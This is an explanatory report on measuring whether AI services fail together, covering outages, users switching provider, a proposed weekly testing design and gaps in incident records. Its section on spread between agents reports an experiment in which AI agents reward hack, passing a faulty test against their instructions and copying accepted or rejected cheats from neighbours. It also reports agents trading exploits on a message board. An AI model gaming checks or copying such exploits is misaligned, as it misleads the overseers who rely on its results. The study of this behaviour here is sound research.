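More precise timing helps distinguish a failure that spreads from a shared fault, because a spreading failure must reach one system before the other. But a shared fault can also affect systems at different speeds, and a failure that spreads within a week looks simultaneous in weekly data. A list of each system's suppliers shows which shared failures are possible, but not which happened. For example, Claude and Character.AI both used Google's cloud, yet had no outages on the same day in the data of Chu and colleagues. Only two such days were expected by chance, so their absence does not show that sharing a cloud is harmless.

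### Spread between AI agents

An experimenter can create spread deliberately, as Vaid (2026) did with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code specially to pass it, so an honest agent could only fail the test or report the fault.

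Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running the same model. In each round, agents could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated every time, and 64 planted agents always submitted correct code. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for agents with none.

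The gap between 44% and 2% does not by itself prove that cheating spread. Neighbours working on the same problem may all cheat because the problem makes cheating tempting, much as neighbouring plants suffer in the same drought. The choice of problem clearly mattered, since none of 3,055 submissions on a second problem broke the rule.

Vaid found stronger evidence in experiments that changed only what agents saw. Adding one accepted cheat to a record of teammates' work raised cheating from 9% to 86% for the model GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Rejected cheats also influenced agents. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated.

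The same study contains a clear case of a shared cause. When agents working alone read a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated. None of these agents had a cheat to copy. If an engineer added the sentence to every agent's instructions on the same day, cheating would increase across all of them at once, and an analyst could not tell from the VR across agents whether it had spread from one agent to another.

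The spread of failures also depends on the model and on what agents can read. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the experiments, even when it could see a cheat that had been accepted. The agents in each network were copies of one model and could read each other's code, so the experiments don't show whether failures would spread between services that different companies run separately.

Outside an experiment, it is difficult to tell whether agents influenced one another or were already inclined to act the same way. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses OpenAI agents that exchanged exploits on a message board. The agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that read it may have been more likely to cheat anyway. The foundation considers it unclear how strongly the cheating spread.

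### When users switch provider

Systems taking a test do not compete, but services share a pool of users. If one service fails and its users move to another, the first handles fewer requests and the second handles more. This compensation in requests handled resembles what happens when competing species share a fixed supply of food. A table of outages would not show it, because the second service keeps working.

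Compensation stops when the second provider reaches its capacity. Users who switch providers can therefore steady the total number of requests handled in a small outage but cause a joint failure in a large one. Suppose two providers each receive 100 requests a second and can each handle 130. If one fails and 20% of its users switch, the other handles 120 requests a second, so the total falls from 200 to 120 rather than to 100. If half of them switch, the other receives 150. It may turn away the extra 20, or it may fail completely and bring the total to zero.

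The evidence for such overloads is only suggestive. In June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity failed at about the same time. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reports that a surge in requests put Perplexity over capacity. The surge could have come from users displaced by the other outages, but the report does not show where the requests came from.

ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* reports that after the outages of September 2026, some users suggested that people leaving Grok and Claude had overloaded ChatGPT. The order of events fits this explanation, but OpenAI blamed a routing error. Complaints about Gemini lasted from about 14:45 to 15:15 UTC, almost exactly the period between the start of ChatGPT's routing error and OpenAI's fix. Users may have moved to Gemini, or both services may have depended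 on something that failed. Records of how many requests each service received would help decide between these possibilities.

### A proposed measurement

The following design is a proposal. Every week, a testing team gives five AI systems the same 1,000 tasks. For each system, the team records the share of answers that are wrong and, separately, the share of requests that receive no answer. Because the tasks stay the same, changes in task difficulty cannot make the systems' error rates rise and fall together.

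The team then calculates VR for each of the two measures, both overall and separately for fluctuations shorter and longer than four weeks. To check whether the results could be due to chance, it compares them with results from cyclically shifted series, which preserve each system's persistence. Chu and colleagues found such persistence in OpenAI's weekly incident counts, which were correlated with counts up to 12 weeks earlier. For daily outage records, the team should shift each series by whole weeks to keep weekdays aligned, so that a shared weekday pattern is not mistaken for a closer link.

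By Schluter's test, 95% of VRs for independent systems would fall between about 0.65 and 1.42 after 52 weeks. The true VR would have to be about 1.7 to give an 80% chance of detecting synchrony, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.18 among five equally variable systems or 0.08 among ten. The 95% range is wider within each of the two timescale bands, about 0.53 to 1.62, because each band contains only half the information.

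These ranges assume that one week's errors do not carry over to the next. If each week's deviation is on average 0.7 times the previous one, 52 weeks provide only about as much information as 18 independent weeks, and the range for the overall VR widens to roughly 0.45 to 1.75.

Randomness in the answers also makes synchrony harder to detect. If a system has an error rate of 10% on 1,000 tasks, this randomness can move its weekly result by almost one percentage point. If the real fluctuations are about that large and have a VR of 2, the measured VR is only about 1.5. More tasks, or several attempts at each, would reduce this problem.

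VR does not distinguish shared bad weeks from shared good ones, so the team should count joint extremes separately. For example, it could mark each system's five worst weeks of the year and count the weeks in which at least three of the five systems are marked. Independent systems would average about 0.4 such weeks a year, and would have three or more in fewer than one year in a hundred. Comparing this count with the same count for the five best weeks would show whether the association is stronger in bad weeks than in good ones. Persistence makes clusters of bad weeks more likely, so cyclic shifts are needed here too.

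### Updates, changing tests and missing incidents

Model updates are the most serious obstacle, because a new model can permanently change a system's error rate. If several companies release better models in the same season, their error rates fall together and VR rises, even if the systems never have a bad week at the same time. The team could test fixed versions for as long as providers offer them, or analyse the periods between updates separately. But VR is imprecise over short periods, and in 13 weeks independent systems could have a VR anywhere from 0.39 to 1.90.

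Changing the test causes a similar error. If the team adds harder tasks one week, or replaces tasks that have become too easy, every system appears to get worse at once, so new tasks need their own series. Even an unchanged test can become easier if its questions leak into training data, so the team has to keep the tasks secret. If the team corrects the answer key, it also has to rescore all earlier weeks.

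Incident records have gaps that are hard to see. IsDown's two reports list no official incidents for xAI, then the maker of Grok, in January or February 2026. A service with no recorded incidents has no variance and cannot contribute to VR, even if it fails often. If companies report only the outages that make the news, the records could also exaggerate synchrony, because joint failures attract more attention.

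The results also depend on how failures are counted. The OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) treats the September failures as a single event and includes Gemini, although Google had acknowledged no incident. A weekly total based on such entries would count one failure, while a table with a column for each provider would count three or four.

Status pages are easier to use when their data is collected automatically. *FAILS* (Battaglini-Fischer, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this, and Chu and colleagues have published their data. Incidents that a company never reported are missing from both sources.

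Regular test requests from outside would catch many of these, but if the testing team's internet connection fails, every AI system will appear to fail at once. Two teams on separate networks could correct for this, just as ecologists can with two independent counts of the same animals.
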